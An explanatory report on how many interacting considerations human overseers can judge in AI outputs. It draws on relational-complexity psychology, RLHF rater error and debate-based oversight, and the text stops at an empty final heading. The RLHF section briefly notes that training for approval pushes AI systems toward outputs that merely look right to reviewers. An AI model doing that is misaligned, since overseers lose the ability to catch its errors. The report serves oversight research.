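# How many interacting considerations human overseers can reliably judge in AI outputs

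## What human overseers judge, and why interaction makes it hard

Human overseers judge what artificial intelligence (AI) systems produce, and their judgements are used to train the systems, correct them or approve their work. Overseers include raters, who compare or score a system's answers, and judges, who hear two AI systems argue and pick a winner. The considerations an overseer has to weigh are the facts that bear on whether an AI's conclusion is right and that can vary from case to case. An overseer can check some considerations one by one, but others interact, which means that the effect of one on the conclusion depends on the value of another.

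Psychologists measure this kind of difficulty by relational complexity, the number of variables a person must relate at once in the hardest step of a task. In their experiments, adults could relate at most about four. If that limit carries over to overseers, even a careful and well-informed person with every relevant fact in view will be unable to judge some AI outputs reliably.

### How a judgement becomes a training signal

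The standard way to shape AI behaviour with human judgement is reinforcement learning from human feedback. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review, describes the steps. Developers take a language model already trained on a large body of text and train it further on good answers written by people. Raters then see pairs of responses to the same prompt and say which is better. The developers use these comparisons to train a second model, the reward model, which takes a prompt x and a response y and returns a number, r(x, y), that should be higher for responses people prefer. Finally, they adjust the language model so that its responses get higher rewards.

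The textbook *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) gives practical reasons for using comparisons and a separate reward model. Direct scores are inconsistent, so developers ask the simpler question of which output is better. Human feedback is also expensive, and a reward model can stand in for the rater on responses that no person has looked at. The practice is current. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for its model Claude Sonnet 5 says that the company engages paid workers for "preference selection", among other tasks.

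Because the reward model extends the raters' choices to new cases, it extends their mistakes as well. Some mistakes are random, as when a tired rater clicks the wrong button, and enough further ratings will outweigh them. *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, a post from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), the British government's research body on the risks of advanced AI, treats the human as a function H: X → ΔY, from questions to probability distributions over answers. A procedure can correct for random errors in H by asking often enough, but if H is systematically wrong about a question, asking again produces the same error, and the procedure has to find other questions that avoid it.

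UK AISI's *Cognitive Science*, a research agenda that the institute's chief scientist, Geoffrey Irving, posted in August 2025, frames the whole problem as one of systematic human error. It assumes that someone could in theory establish how good an AI model's outputs are, even if nobody can tell immediately. Developers shape the model using the preferences of human raters, who know less about the task than the model does. The problem is how to get good outputs from this process. Raters may have odd prior beliefs, limited attention, cognitive biases, flawed reasoning and moral blind spots, and any of these can skew the training signal in a consistent direction.

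Overload from interacting considerations is not on that list by name, but it fits under limited attention or flawed reasoning. It produces systematic error if overloaded people all drop the same awkward consideration. If they guess instead, their errors are noise, and training mostly loses information. A 2005 University of Queensland press release quotes a similar warning from the psychologist Graeme Halford, that an overloaded worker may fall back on a simplified version of the task.

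Training can make such errors harder to find. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, point out that training a system for human approval pushes it to produce outputs that look right to reviewers. The mistakes that survive will tend to be the ones reviewers are least likely to catch.

### Scalable oversight, debate and consultancy

Scalable oversight methods aim to let people supervise AI systems on tasks they could not judge unaided. UK AISI describes the general idea as reducing a hard problem to easier ones that people can judge reliably. One scalable oversight method is to give the rater an AI assistant.

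In debate, two AI systems argue for opposing answers and a judge picks the winner. Bowman's *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness* describes a version in which the judge is human, the question has two possible answers, and the debaters know more or argue better than the judge. The judge should be able to check the evidence they present, and may decline to decide if neither side makes a compelling case.

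Researchers compare debate with consultancy, in which one AI system argues for one answer and the judge questions it. *Confirmation bias* (2025) notes that in the experiments where debate outperformed consultancy, the consultant argued for the correct answer only half the time, so a judge who always believed the consultant would have done no better than chance.

Near the end, Bowman asks what happens if even the simplest argument for an answer is "too complex for any judge", and leaves the question open. An argument can be too complex in more than one way, and the remedies differ, so a designer needs to know which kind of complexity is the problem.

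### Length, missing expertise and interaction

Suppose an AI system recommends a drug dose, and an overseer must judge whether it is right. This may be hard because the supporting report is forty pages long, in which case more time helps, or because the overseer knows no pharmacology, in which case a specialist helps. But the dose may also be right only for a certain combination of body weight, kidney function and other medication, none of which settles the question alone. That can make the judgment hard even for a pharmacist reading a one-paragraph report, and it is much less clear what would help.

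These difficulties tend to occur together, which makes studies of raters hard to interpret. *From Feelings to Metrics* (2026) had annotators compare answers involving code on seven dimensions, from the point of view of a user unlike themselves. Several annotators said afterwards that they had skimmed the longest responses and relied on rules of thumb. Human annotators agreed with each other about 94% of the time on the original prompts. On prompts tailored to a particular user, they agreed 40% of the time, though the sample was small and the spread very wide. The tailored prompts drew longer responses and also added requirements specific to the user, which gave the annotators more to weigh together. The comparison therefore does not separate the effect of length from the effect of the added requirements.

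*Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), a project that collected preference data for reward models, shows the effect of missing expertise more clearly. On objective tasks, the agreement rate was 81% for people working without AI tools and 87% for people working with a language model. On subjective tasks, the rates were 76% and 77%. So the language model helped mainly where knowledge and fact-checking matter.

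*An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation* (2019) comes closer to separating the effect of length from other burdens. It varied several features of machine-generated explanations and measured how long people took to answer questions about them. New concepts slowed people down in both subject areas. Extra lines had a statistically significant effect in only one area, and repeated variables in neither. Length is therefore not the only source of difficulty. The null result for repeated variables is little evidence about the effect of interaction, though, because a variable can appear in many lines without changing what another variable does.

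### A choice of restaurant

Interaction is easiest to see in a case that requires no expertise. *Processing Capacity Defined by Relational Complexity*, a 1998 paper by the psychologists Halford, Wilson and Phillips, uses the example of choosing a restaurant. Suppose a friend recommends an expensive restaurant, and someone has to judge whether the recommendation is sound.

If the choice of restaurant depends only on money, a person can decide by checking how much they have. The rule for choosing is a set of ordered pairs, each matching an amount of money with a restaurant or group of restaurants. This is a binary relation because it relates two variables, the amount of money and the choice itself.

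The choice of restaurant may also depend on the importance of the occasion. An important occasion calls for a more expensive restaurant, but perhaps more so when there is plenty of money than when there is little. Knowing whether the occasion is important is then no longer useful by itself. An anniversary may justify the friend's recommendation for someone who is well off but do little to justify it for someone who is not. The rule is now a set of triples (money, importance, restaurant), which is a ternary relation.

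The last factor is hunger, which may lead people to spend freely unless they are really poor. Whoever checks the recommendation must now work out how hunger affects spending for someone with this much money on this kind of occasion. This involves a quaternary relation, which is a set of four-part combinations.

If each factor has two levels, every added factor doubles the number of situations, so three factors give eight. Eight situations need not be hard to judge. If each factor added a fixed sum to the sensible bill regardless of the others, a person would need only three facts and could add the sums one at a time. This doesn't work when the factors interact, because nobody can say how much hunger adds without knowing about the money.

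This is why many independent checks can be easier than a few that interact. Halford and colleagues give the example of counting peas in a box, which takes many steps but none that demands much. Confirming that each of forty cited documents exists is similar. An overseer may get bored and make mistakes, but the fortieth check is no harder than the first.

Halford and colleagues take a puzzle from the psychologist Sweller: if five days after the day before yesterday is Friday, what day is tomorrow? The puzzle is short and requires only knowing the days of the week, yet most people find it maddening. It is easy when written out in steps. Five days before Friday is Sunday, so the day before yesterday was Sunday, today is Tuesday and tomorrow is Wednesday. But to see what the steps are, a person must already have related several of the elements to one another. They observe that people feel the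 load most when planning the procedure. People can reduce the load, mainly through decomposition (taking a judgement in smaller steps) and chunking (treating several related items as one unit), but finding a good split can itself be the hard part.

### Why having the facts in view is not enough

An overseer with the whole output on the screen has less to remember, but must still work out how the considerations in it interact. Working memory, the small store of information that a person can keep active and use while thinking, is involved in both storage and processing. For example, someone adding 79 and 86 in their head first adds 9 and 6, then has to keep the partial result for later, which is storage. The adding is processing, because the 9 and the 6 jointly determine an answer that a person who merely remembers both numbers has not yet computed.

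Experiments give good reason to distinguish storing information from thinking. *The multicomponent model of working memory fifty years on* (Hitch, Allen and Baddeley, 2024) describes the studies that led to the model. Healthy adults held irrelevant material in short-term memory while they reasoned, understood prose or learned lists of words. A load well below the limit of memory did little or no harm, and even a full load caused only moderate interference. If storing and thinking used the same resource, a full load should have severely impaired performance. Hitch and colleagues concluded that short-term storage is only part of working memory, and that a separate component with limited capacity controls attention.

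Readers of a written page don't have to hold as much in memory, but they still have to work out how the pieces fit together. Halford and colleagues give the example "The boy the girl the man saw met slept." Every word is common and stays in view, but it takes effort to work out that the man saw the girl, the girl met the boy and the boy slept. A reader has to match three people to the subjects of three verbs and the objects of two, and can't be certain of any match before grasping the whole sentence. Data can be hard to interpret for the same reason. In *How many variables can humans process?* (2005), people interpreted interactions that were displayed in graphs, and their accuracy still fell to chance once the interaction had five variables.

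In the University of Queensland's *New insights into human intelligence* (1998), Halford says that decision makers become overloaded when they must integrate too much in a single decision, even though they typically have "all the requisite knowledge and skills".

### How far the psychology carries over to AI

Most of this evidence comes from people reading graphs, sentences and puzzles, so applying it to people judging AI outputs is mostly an inference. The inference is reasonable because people use the same minds for both tasks, but an AI's answer is open-ended prose or code, and overseers can reread it, take notes and ask questions. Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues argue in *The Cognitive Science of AI Alignment* that known distortions of human judgement contaminate the feedback that trains production systems. They add that researchers have rarely applied the literature on those distortions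 to the evaluation of open-ended language.

Interaction plainly arises in at least one part of AI oversight. Bowkis and colleagues consider how people might combine many research results to assess whether a new AI system is safe. This would be straightforward if the results were independent, but experiments share assumptions and methods, and AI agents that carry out the research share training data. How much a second favourable result adds therefore depends on whether it has the same weak spot as the first. An assessment that gets these dependencies wrong can fail badly even when every individual result is correct. This is an argument about what could happen, not a measurement of what reviewers can do.

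Studies of people overseeing AI agents, systems that carry out many steps on their own, suggest that oversight is difficult but don't isolate the cause. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) write that to approve an agent's actions, an overseer must follow its plan, goals, current state and past actions, and foresee unintended results. They add that governance frameworks require people to interpret outputs and intervene, but barely address whether anyone can realistically do so at each decision point. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) followed 36 people who oversaw agents' work. They inspected outputs and ran tests but still missed defects, and their confidence stayed flat from task to task. Interaction among considerations may have contributed, but the main failure was that participants never produced the evidence that would have exposed the defect, which a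 greater capacity to process information would not have supplied. Claims below about how many interacting considerations overseers can manage are therefore inferences from psychology, unless accompanied by a test on people judging AI outputs.

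## Counting the considerations that must be weighed together

Someone who designs a judging procedure learns little from counting facts, because a judgement that involves forty facts can be easy and one that involves four can be very hard. The useful number is the judgement's effective complexity, which is the number of variables a person must still relate at once, in the hardest step, after using every shortcut that loses no information and that people can carry out. To find it, an analyst needs a definition of a relation, a way to test whether the relation splits into smaller ones, and knowledge of how people actually do the task. That knowledge is usually the hardest of the three to get.

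### Relations as tables

Halford and colleagues define an n-ary relation as a set of n-tuples, which are ordered lists of n entries. A relation can be pictured as a table with a column for each variable and a row for each n-tuple. If S₁, S₂, …, Sₙ are the sets of values that the n variables can take, then S₁ × S₂ × … × Sₙ is the set of all possible rows, and the relation R is the subset of rows that hold. For example, "larger than" is a binary relation that contains (cat, mouse) but not (mouse, cat). The number of columns, n, is the relational complexity before anyone tries to reduce it.

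The conclusion counts as a variable too, as the choice of restaurant did earlier. If the right drug dose depends on body weight, kidney function and other medication, the overseer has to grasp which combinations of these make a proposed dose right or wrong, so the verdict is a fourth variable. Halford and colleagues state the general rule that an interaction between N factors corresponds to a relation among N + 1 variables, the N factors and the outcome. A limit of about four variables therefore leaves room for only about three considerations.

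A column counts only if its entries vary. *A reconstruction theory of relational schema induction*, a more recent treatment, describes each of the sets as a "dimension of (task) variation". *Relational Complexity Metric Is Effective*, the reply that Halford, Wilson and Phillips wrote to critics of their 1998 paper, has a neat illustration. Suppose people must solve for x in these equations:

- x + 4 = 7, x + 3 = 7, x + 4 = 8, x + 3 = 8
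- x + 1 = 7, x + 1 = 8, x + 1 = 5, x + 1 = 6

Three things vary in the top set of equations: x, the number added to it and the total. Only two vary in the bottom set, because the number added is always 1. A measure based on symbols still rates both sets as equally complex, since every equation has five symbols. The reply supports its claim that the bottom set is easier only with intuition, though the claim is hard to dispute. By the same reasoning, an overseer who checks doses can leave kidney function out of the count when all the patients have healthy kidneys, but not on a kidney ward, where kidney function varies.

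### The hardest step and the easiest strategy

Halford and colleagues define a task's complexity as the number of interacting variables that a person must represent in parallel to perform its most complex process, using the least demanding strategy available to humans. Only the most complex process matters because people take steps one after another. Once they finish a step and keep its result, they no longer need to relate the variables inside it.

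The definition refers to the least demanding strategy because people generally use an easy method if they have one. An analyst who assumed a clumsy method could make almost any task look too complex. People must also be able to carry out the strategy, which rules out procedures that suit a computer but no overseer could follow.

If Sunday is day 1 and Friday is day 6, the earlier puzzle about which day is tomorrow becomes the equation x + 5 − 2 − 1 = 6, where x is tomorrow. The psychologist Sweller had held that two tasks with the same structure must have the same relational complexity. Halford, Wilson and Phillips disagree in their reply. People learned at school to break an equation into steps, each relating at most three numbers, as 5 − 2 = 3 does. The version in words has no ready-made steps, and finding them is the hard part. The count must therefore be based on the process people use,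 which differs between the two versions even though the table is the same.

Working conditions can also change the process. The reply gives the example of two statements, "John is smarter than Stan" and "Tom is smarter than John". The first leaves John in first or second place out of three, and the second leaves him in second or third. Both statements are needed to put John in the middle, so a person who works this out mentally has to relate three people at once. But a child who lays down coloured blocks as the statements arrive never has to consider more than one relation per decision. An overseer with pen and paper may be in the same position, and an analyst should find out before counting.

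### Splitting a relation and rejoining it

A judgement written as a table with n columns may not require a person to consider all n together. Halford and colleagues test this by splitting the table into smaller tables, joining them again and checking whether the original comes back. If it does, the split has lost no information, and a person can work with the smaller tables. The effective complexity is the smallest number of variables to which people can reduce the table in this way.

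Their example begins with three facts. John played tennis at the school, John played soccer at the park, and Mark played soccer at the park. Each fact involves a person, a game and a place, so together they look like a ternary relation. But the facts can be split into two smaller tables. One pairs people with games (John with tennis, John with soccer, Mark with soccer), and the other pairs games with places (tennis with the school, soccer with the park). Joining the tables wherever the game matches gives back exactly the original three facts, because each game is played in only one place, whoever is playing. The effective complexity is therefore binary.

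Adding a fourth fact, that Mark played soccer at the school, means the table of games and places must pair soccer with the school as well as the park. Since John also plays soccer, rejoining the tables produces a row that matches none of the four facts.

| Person | Game | Place | Among the four facts? | Returned by rejoining? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| John | tennis | school | yes | yes |
| John | soccer | park | yes | yes |
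| Mark | soccer | park | yes | yes |
| Mark | soccer | school | yes | yes |
| John | soccer | school | **no** | yes |

Splitting by person or by place also produces false rows. Even all three pairwise tables together can't rule out the false row in which John plays soccer at the school, because John played soccer, John played at the school, and somebody played soccer at the school. The relation is now truly ternary, so a reader given only pairwise summaries couldn't spot the false row, even though each summary is accurate.

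In an appendix to the paper's preprint, Halford and colleagues give a purer case, the statement that x is greater than y times z, for positive rational numbers. For any values of two of the variables, some value of the third makes the statement true, so a table of possible pairs rules out nothing. By contrast, "a is larger than b, which is larger than c" can be fully reconstructed from its pairs.

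Halford and colleagues argue that a person must process a three-part relation in full before using a label to split it into binary ones. For example, "John played tennis at the school" could be labeled event JTS, and a table could then pair JTS with John, with tennis and with the school. An AI system could supply the labels, but the overseer would then have to trust them or check them, and checking also requires processing the full relation.

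The test as described shows only whether a split loses anything. *Wholes and Parts in General Systems Methodology* (Zwick, 2001) describes a broader family of methods, called reconstructability analysis, which splits probability distributions as well as tables of facts and looks for models that keep both error and complexity low. An auditor with a large set of past cases could use these methods to estimate how much a split loses, which is often more useful.

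### A method for real tasks

Halford, Cowan and Andrews turned these ideas into the Method for Analysis of Relational Complexity in 2007. *Planning Following Stroke* (Andrews, Halford and colleagues, 2014) sets out its main criteria. The analyst must start from sound knowledge of how people perform the task and must allow for decomposition and chunking. The analyst assumes that people use the least complex representation that works, and build a more complex one only when it fails. A task with several steps is as complex as its most complex step.

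Halford, Andrews and colleagues (2012) offer guidance in *Computational models of relational processes in cognitive development* on where the method is worth using. Capacity influences performance most when a task's structure makes it hard to split, while knowledge matters more when people can split the task into simple parts.

Andrews and colleagues applied the method to the Tower of London, a puzzle in which people move four coloured discs among three poles to reach a target arrangement. In one problem, the solver moves the blue disc to the middle pole and then puts the black disc on top of it. Neither move depends on the other, so at each step the solver relates a disc to a pole, which is a binary relation.

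Another problem requires the white disc to go to the right-hand pole, but the yellow disc is lying on top of it and must first go to the middle. The plan has four slots, two for discs and two for destinations. Andrews and colleagues count three, because the solver can think of the yellow disc as whatever is in the way. In a harder problem, the yellow disc must leave its pole, wait while the white disc moves, and then come back. That plan has six slots. The researchers reduce these to four by treating the first two moves as one unit, which the solver unpacks afterwards. The counts were a good indicator of how difficult people found the problems.

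It is easy to go wrong in deciding what to count. Phillips shows this in *Measuring relational complexity in oddity discrimination tasks* with the task of picking the odd one out from two triangles and a circle. The odd object differs from a second object, and the second object is the same as a third. "Differs" and "same" each relate two things, so the task might be binary. But the word "and" joins two relations with two slots each, which makes four. Two of those slots hold the same object, which reduces the count to three, and Phillips remarks that "one person's quaternary relation may be another person's ternary relation".

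Phillips's remedy comes from database design. The analyst writes down every basic fact that bears on the task, breaks up any that combine simpler facts, and removes any that don't affect the answer. For the shapes, the analyst keeps "the first object is a square" but removes the fact that one square is to the left of another. The analyst then identifies the variables and relations that remain. By this method, picking the odd shape is binary. Phillips admits that the choice of variables still rests on common sense, and calls this potentially the weakest stage, but the list makes the assumptions visible so that others can dispute them.

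To count the considerations in an overseer's judgement, an analyst roughly starts by listing the facts that could change the verdict, leaving out those that are constant across the cases at hand. The analyst then watches some overseers, or asks them, to learn what order they take things in and what they write down. For each step, the analyst lists the variables the overseer must relate, including the step's result, and checks whether the relation can be split into smaller ones. The effective complexity is the largest number of variables that must still be related in a single step. The preprint adds a last stage that auditors may be tempted to skip. Because the count is a prediction, the analyst should test it by varying complexity while holding other sources of difficulty steady.

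### One software change under four rules

Suppose an AI system says a software change is safe, and an overseer has to decide whether that is right. Safety depends on four yes/no facts, A, B, C and D, which gives sixteen possible cases. Assume the overseer can check each fact, knows the rule that connects them to safety, and has no reason to think any case more likely than another. A table of these cases has five columns under every rule, one for each fact and one for the verdict, but the difficulty of the judgement depends almost entirely on the rule.

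Under Rule 1, all four facts must hold. The facts might be that the change has passed its tests, a backup exists, the author had permission, and no other program relies on the old version. The overseer checks the facts one at a time and stops at the first failure. Each check is binary because it relates two things, one fact and the decision whether to go on.

The five-column table fails the reduction test if one applies the test literally. If any one entry is removed from the false row "all four hold, unsafe", the remaining entries appear together in some true row, so no collection of smaller tables can exclude the false row. The failure comes from how the table is written. A table of only the safe cases has a single row, (yes, yes, yes, yes), which splits into four one-column tables that rejoin to give the original table. Halford and colleagues allow for this when they note that adding variables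 by conjunction (joining conditions with "and") need not add complexity.

**Rule 2: an even number of facts must hold.** For example, each fact could be whether one of four components reverses a list, and the change is safe if the list ends up in its original order. An overseer who knows only three of the facts has a 50% chance of being right, the same as one who knows none. This relation does as badly as possible on the literal reduction test, because any four of its five columns contain every possible combination, so the smaller tables rule out nothing. Yet an overseer can solve it easily by starting at "even", switching between "even" and "odd" each time a fact holds, and checking the final tally. Each step is a ternary relation between the old tally, the next fact and the new tally.

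**Rule 3: A + B must equal C + D,** where a fact counts as 1 if it holds and 0 if not. A and B could be the facts that two parts of the program each open a database connection, and C and D that two other parts each close one. The change is safe if the program closes as many connections as it opens. That happens in six of the sixteen cases: one with none opened or closed, four with one opened and one closed, and one with two opened and two closed. The chance of safety is therefore 3/8, and learning any single fact leaves it at 3/8.

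An overseer can replace A and B with the number of connections they open (0, 1 or 2). A yes/no summary isn't enough. "Does either part open a connection?" doesn't distinguish one connection from two, "Do both?" doesn't distinguish none from one, and "Does exactly one?" doesn't distinguish none from two. The overseer counts the connections opened, counts those closed and compares the counts, and no step relates more than three variables.

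**Rule 4: B selects C or D, and A flips the result.** Suppose the program checks a list of names to keep an outsider out. B is whether it checks the new list instead of the old one. C is whether the outsider's name is on the new list, and D is whether it is on the old list. Normally the program blocks everyone on the list. A is whether a setting reverses this, so that only people on the list are admitted. The change is safe if the selected list includes the outsider when A is "no", or omits the outsider when A is "yes".

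Grouping A with B doesn't simplify the judgment, though an overseer might naturally group them because both are settings. Each of their four combinations leads to a different instruction about the lists, so a summary has to distinguish all four. Grouping B, C and D does simplify it, because they affect the verdict only by determining whether the outsider is on the selected list. That yes/no answer and A together give the verdict.

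### How to tell whether a summary loses anything

Trying out summaries one at a time is slow, and an analyst may miss a good one. In the 1950s, Robert Ashenhurst found a general test while studying how to decompose switching functions, the yes/no rules that electrical circuits carry out. The analyst divides the considerations into two groups and makes a table with a column for every combination of values in the group to be summarised and a row for every combination in the other group. The analyst then fills in the verdicts and counts the distinct columns. Here is the table for Rule 3, with A and B as the group to be summarised:

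| | Neither A nor B | Only A | Only B | Both A and B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Neither C nor D** | safe | unsafe | unsafe | unsafe |
| **Only C** | unsafe | safe | safe | unsafe |
| **Only D** | unsafe | safe | safe | unsafe |
| **Both C and D** | unsafe | unsafe | unsafe | safe |

The columns for "only A" and "only B" are identical, so there are three distinct columns, and the summary needs three values. If two columns match, the verdict is the same for both whatever the overseer learns about C and D, so the summary can merge them. If two columns differ, they differ in some row, and a summary that merged them would give the wrong verdict for at least one of the two cases in that row. The number of distinct columns is therefore the smallest number of values that a lossless summary can have. Ashenhurst studied the case of two distinct columns, where a single yes/no signal can replace the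 whole group.

For Rule 4, grouping A with B gives four columns, all distinct. Grouping B, C and D gives eight columns, only two of them distinct. The results for all the rules follow.

| Rule | Safe cases out of 16 | Distinct columns for A and B | A lossless summary | Hardest step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. All hold | 1 | 2 | whether A and B both hold | binary, with a checklist |
| 2. Even number | 8 | 2 | whether an odd or even number of A and B hold | ternary, with a tally |
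| 3. A + B = C + D | 6 | 3 | how many of A and B hold | ternary, with counts |
| 4. Select and flip | 8 | 4 | for B, C and D: whether the outsider is on the selected list | quaternary, or lower if the overseer checks B first |

In the last entry, an overseer who forms the summary in one go must relate four variables: B, C, D and the answer. Ashenhurst's test shows that no yes/no summary can replace any pair among B, C and D. But an overseer who looks at B first can go straight to the selected list, and then no step relates more than three variables. So choosing what to look at next can sometimes reduce the number of variables an overseer must relate at once, even when no yes/no summary can replace a pair of them.

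### Interaction and decomposability

The four rules show that considerations can interact without an overseer having to weigh them all together. Under Rule 1, the considerations interact because the effect of one depends on the others. For example, if the tests have failed, whether a backup exists makes no difference to the verdict. Yet an overseer can still check them one by one with a checklist.

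If the sixteen cases are weighted equally, a statistical analysis of Rule 2 would find no effect of any single fact, pair or trio, because the whole pattern is a four-way interaction. The same analysis of Rule 4 would find two-way and three-way interactions but no four-way interaction. Rule 2 is therefore the more complex when judged by its highest interaction. But applying Rule 2 takes only a tally, whereas the obvious way of grouping the facts doesn't work for Rule 4.

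Statistical interaction is different from decomposability. Two considerations interact statistically when changing one changes the effect of the other. Decomposability depends on whether a small intermediate result can hold everything that matters about the considerations already checked. For Rule 2, that result only has to be "odd" or "even", however strongly the facts interact.

In their reply, Halford, Wilson and Phillips describe the core of their method as the principle that "sources of information cannot be processed serially when they interact". Rule 2 refutes the literal version of this principle. A narrower version survives, in which a person can't tell what an interacting fact means for the verdict by looking at it alone, but may still be able to take it in alone and update a running result. They seem to accept this narrower version in the same reply. They treat the proportion a/b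 = c/d as a quaternary relation, but point out that someone can check 4/8 = 12/24 by working out that each side is 0.5 and comparing the results. They add that planning this method, or understanding why it is valid, still requires a grasp of all four terms together.

For an auditor, the number of interacting considerations, plus one for the verdict, is only a starting figure. It is the number of variables an overseer would have to relate without any useful intermediate results.

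### What the count leaves out

To put a real argument into a table, an analyst has to decide what the considerations are, where one stops and the next begins, and how finely to divide their values. Ten yes/no considerations already give 1,024 cases, and most considerations in a medical or legal argument are not yes/no. The exercise is also somewhat circular, because anyone who could fill in the entire table would know in every case whether the AI system was right, and could use the table in place of the overseer. In practice, the analyst works from a simplified rule or a sample of settled cases, and the count is no better than that simplification.

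The count also ignores some kinds of effort. *Constructivist developmental theory is needed in developmental neuroscience* accepts that relational complexity is perhaps the most important part of a task's difficulty, but points out that people must also remember things that don't interact, such as a result they will need later. The count doesn't reflect the size of a summary either, so a running result with two values and one with fifty each count as a single variable, though the second is surely easier to lose track of.

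The most serious difficulty is that the count depends on the strategy the analyst assumes, and experts disagree about strategies. The psychologist Juan Pascual-Leone criticized the 1998 analyses of proportions, balance scales and the Tower of Hanoi in *To appraise developmental difficulty or mental demand, relational complexity is not enough* (1998). According to the reply to his paper, he wanted to count the two ratios in a proportion as well as its four terms, making six variables. Halford, Wilson and Phillips count four, and working out each side separately requires only three at a time.

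Even closely related analyses differ in their counts. In the preprint, Halford and colleagues counted four variables for the opening of a two-disc Tower of Hanoi, where the solver moves a small disc aside so that a larger one can go to its target. Sixteen years later, Andrews and colleagues counted three for a plan of the same form in the Tower of London, because they assumed that solvers don't track the obstructing disc separately. Both counts are defensible, because they describe people who think about the obstacle differently.

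An auditor should therefore record the assumed strategy next to the number and check that the overseers have it. Given the same four facts and Rule 2, a programmer may immediately see that the rule calls for a tally, while another overseer tries to picture all sixteen cases. The hardest step then relates three variables for the programmer and five for the other overseer.

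## How many interacting variables people can handle in experiments

An experiment on how many interacting variables people can handle needs a task they can't easily simplify, because otherwise it measures their shortcuts. Halford and his colleagues asked people to interpret statistical interactions, a task that puts them under strong pressure to consider all the factors together.

### Thirty academics and a graph about cakes

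The main experiment is in *How many variables can humans process?*, by Halford, Rosemary Baker, Julie McCredden and John Bain. Each problem showed a bar graph of invented data on an everyday topic next to an incomplete verbal description, and participants picked the wording that made the description fit the graph. The participants were 30 academic staff and graduate students in psychology and computer science, all experienced in reading this kind of data.

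One of the topics was how much people like different cakes. Suppose the bars show that fresh chocolate cakes score 6 and frozen ones 5, while fresh carrot cakes score 7 and frozen ones 3. People then prefer fresh cakes to frozen ones by 1 point if the cake is chocolate and by 4 points if it is carrot. This 3-point difference is a two-way interaction between freshness and flavour. If the difference is 3 points for iced cakes but only 1 point for plain ones, the interaction is three-way, because it also depends on icing. If the gap between 3 and 1 is itself wider for rich cakes than for low-fat ones, the interaction is four-way.

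Every factor had two levels, so each added factor doubled the number of bars. People might therefore do worse on four-way problems simply because there is more to read. To control for this, the researchers compared one three-way problem (8 bars) with two two-way problems (4 bars each), and one four-way problem (16 bars) with two three-way problems (8 bars each). They also kept the amount of text about equal.

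Accuracy fell significantly from three-way to four-way interactions, and people took longer. They did no better than chance on five-way interactions. Confidence dropped along with performance, according to the University of Queensland's *How much information is too much information?* (2005). In it, Halford recalls participants saying of the four-way problems that "everything fell apart and I had to go back".

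The drop in performance on four-way interactions is the more informative result, because the matched displays rule out graph size as the explanation. The chance-level performance on five-way interactions is more dramatic but harder to interpret, because a graph of five two-level factors has 32 bars, and its size could account for some of the failure.

A person can work out a four-way interaction without considering all four factors at once. They could subtract one bar from its neighbour in each of the eight pairs, then subtract those differences from one another, and so on until one number is left. This takes 8 + 4 + 2 + 1 = 15 subtractions, none of which relates more than three numbers. The paper says only that the task constrains decomposition, which seems right. The limit it measured applies to people who have to grasp the pattern without writing out a table of differences, or who don't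 think of doing so.

### Three considerations or four

The 2005 paper concludes that a structure defined on four variables is at the limit of what people can process. The 1998 paper gives the same limit but counts the outcome as one of the variables. By that count, a four-way interaction relates five variables: freshness, flavour, icing, richness and how much people like the cake. Participants who solved four-way problems, even slowly and with mistakes, would have been handling five.

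The counts agree if freshness and liking merge into one variable. The verbal descriptions encouraged participants to merge them by treating "people prefer fresh cakes to frozen cakes" as a single thing that could grow or shrink. Let L be liking, and define the preference P as L(fresh) − L(frozen). The four-way interaction in L is then a three-way interaction in P, which relates the four variables P, flavour, icing and richness. Halford's description in the press release fits this reading, since it starts from "pairs of bars" and builds relations on top of them.

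Freshness can be merged into a single difference only because it has two levels. With fresh, chilled and frozen cakes, one difference would not capture everything. Merging also loses information, since a 2-point preference could occur whether people love both cakes or hate both.

For overseers, the two ways of counting differ by one consideration. When someone judges whether a proposed dose is right, the verdict is one of the four variables, which leaves room for at most three interacting considerations. Someone who judges which of two doses is better can handle up to four, because they already have a preference to work with and the choice between the doses doesn't count as a separate variable.

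In an older survey, Halford and colleagues asked academics and graduate students experienced with interactions to name the most complex one they could interpret unambiguously and with confidence. Ten said two-way, fourteen said three-way, six said four-way and nobody said five-way. The most common answer implies four variables by the 1998 rule.

Halford and colleagues attribute the spread of answers to the imprecision of the survey, but the spread could equally be real. If so, a third of an expert group could handle no more than two interacting factors, and an average would hide this. The survey didn't compare anyone's answer with their performance, so it can't show which explanation is right. The answers do at least match what teachers tell students. *Interaction (8 of 8)*, a page from an online statistics textbook, says that interactions of four or more factors are usually very difficult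 to interpret.

### The same problems with untrained students

Du and Sun (2022), in *Generating distant analogies facilitates relational integration*, gave problems of the same design to 86 college students. The students knew little about interactions, rating their own knowledge at about 3 on a nine-point scale. They studied worked examples and did practice problems with feedback, then solved two problems of each type by choosing among four options. The graph and text stayed on the screen until they answered.

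Du and Sun label the problems binary, ternary and quaternary by the number of factors, so a quaternary problem is a four-way interaction with four factors and an outcome. They counted a pair of smaller interactions as one problem and scored it the same way as a single larger interaction.

| Problem | Bars | Students with both answers right | All answers right | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
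| Two two-way interactions | 8 | 75 of 86 (87%) | 92% | 24 seconds |
| One three-way interaction | 8 | 65 of 86 (76%) | 84% | 36 seconds |
| Two three-way interactions | 16 | 63 of 86 (73%) | 84% | 52 seconds |
| One four-way interaction | 16 | 50 of 86 (58%) | 72% | 65 seconds |

In the middle two rows, doubling the number of bars without adding a factor made students much slower, but they got the same number of answers right, 144 out of 172. Adding a factor without adding bars reduced the number of correct answers by 21. The amount of material and the degree of interaction therefore seem to harm performance in different ways, at least here. However, the students solved the 16-bar problems last, so practice may have made up for some of the extra reading.

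Both drops in accuracy were statistically significant, and each extra factor roughly halved the odds of a correct answer. But 72% is well above the 25% that guessing would produce, so four-way interactions are hard but not impossible for students with a few minutes' training. Du and Sun did not test five-way interactions.

The experiment also compared two warm-up exercises. Some students completed analogies between distant subjects (a furnace is to coal as a stomach is to what?), and others only judged whether finished analogies were sound. The students who completed analogies were about ten seconds faster on four-way problems, but no more accurate.

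### When a fourth variable costs little

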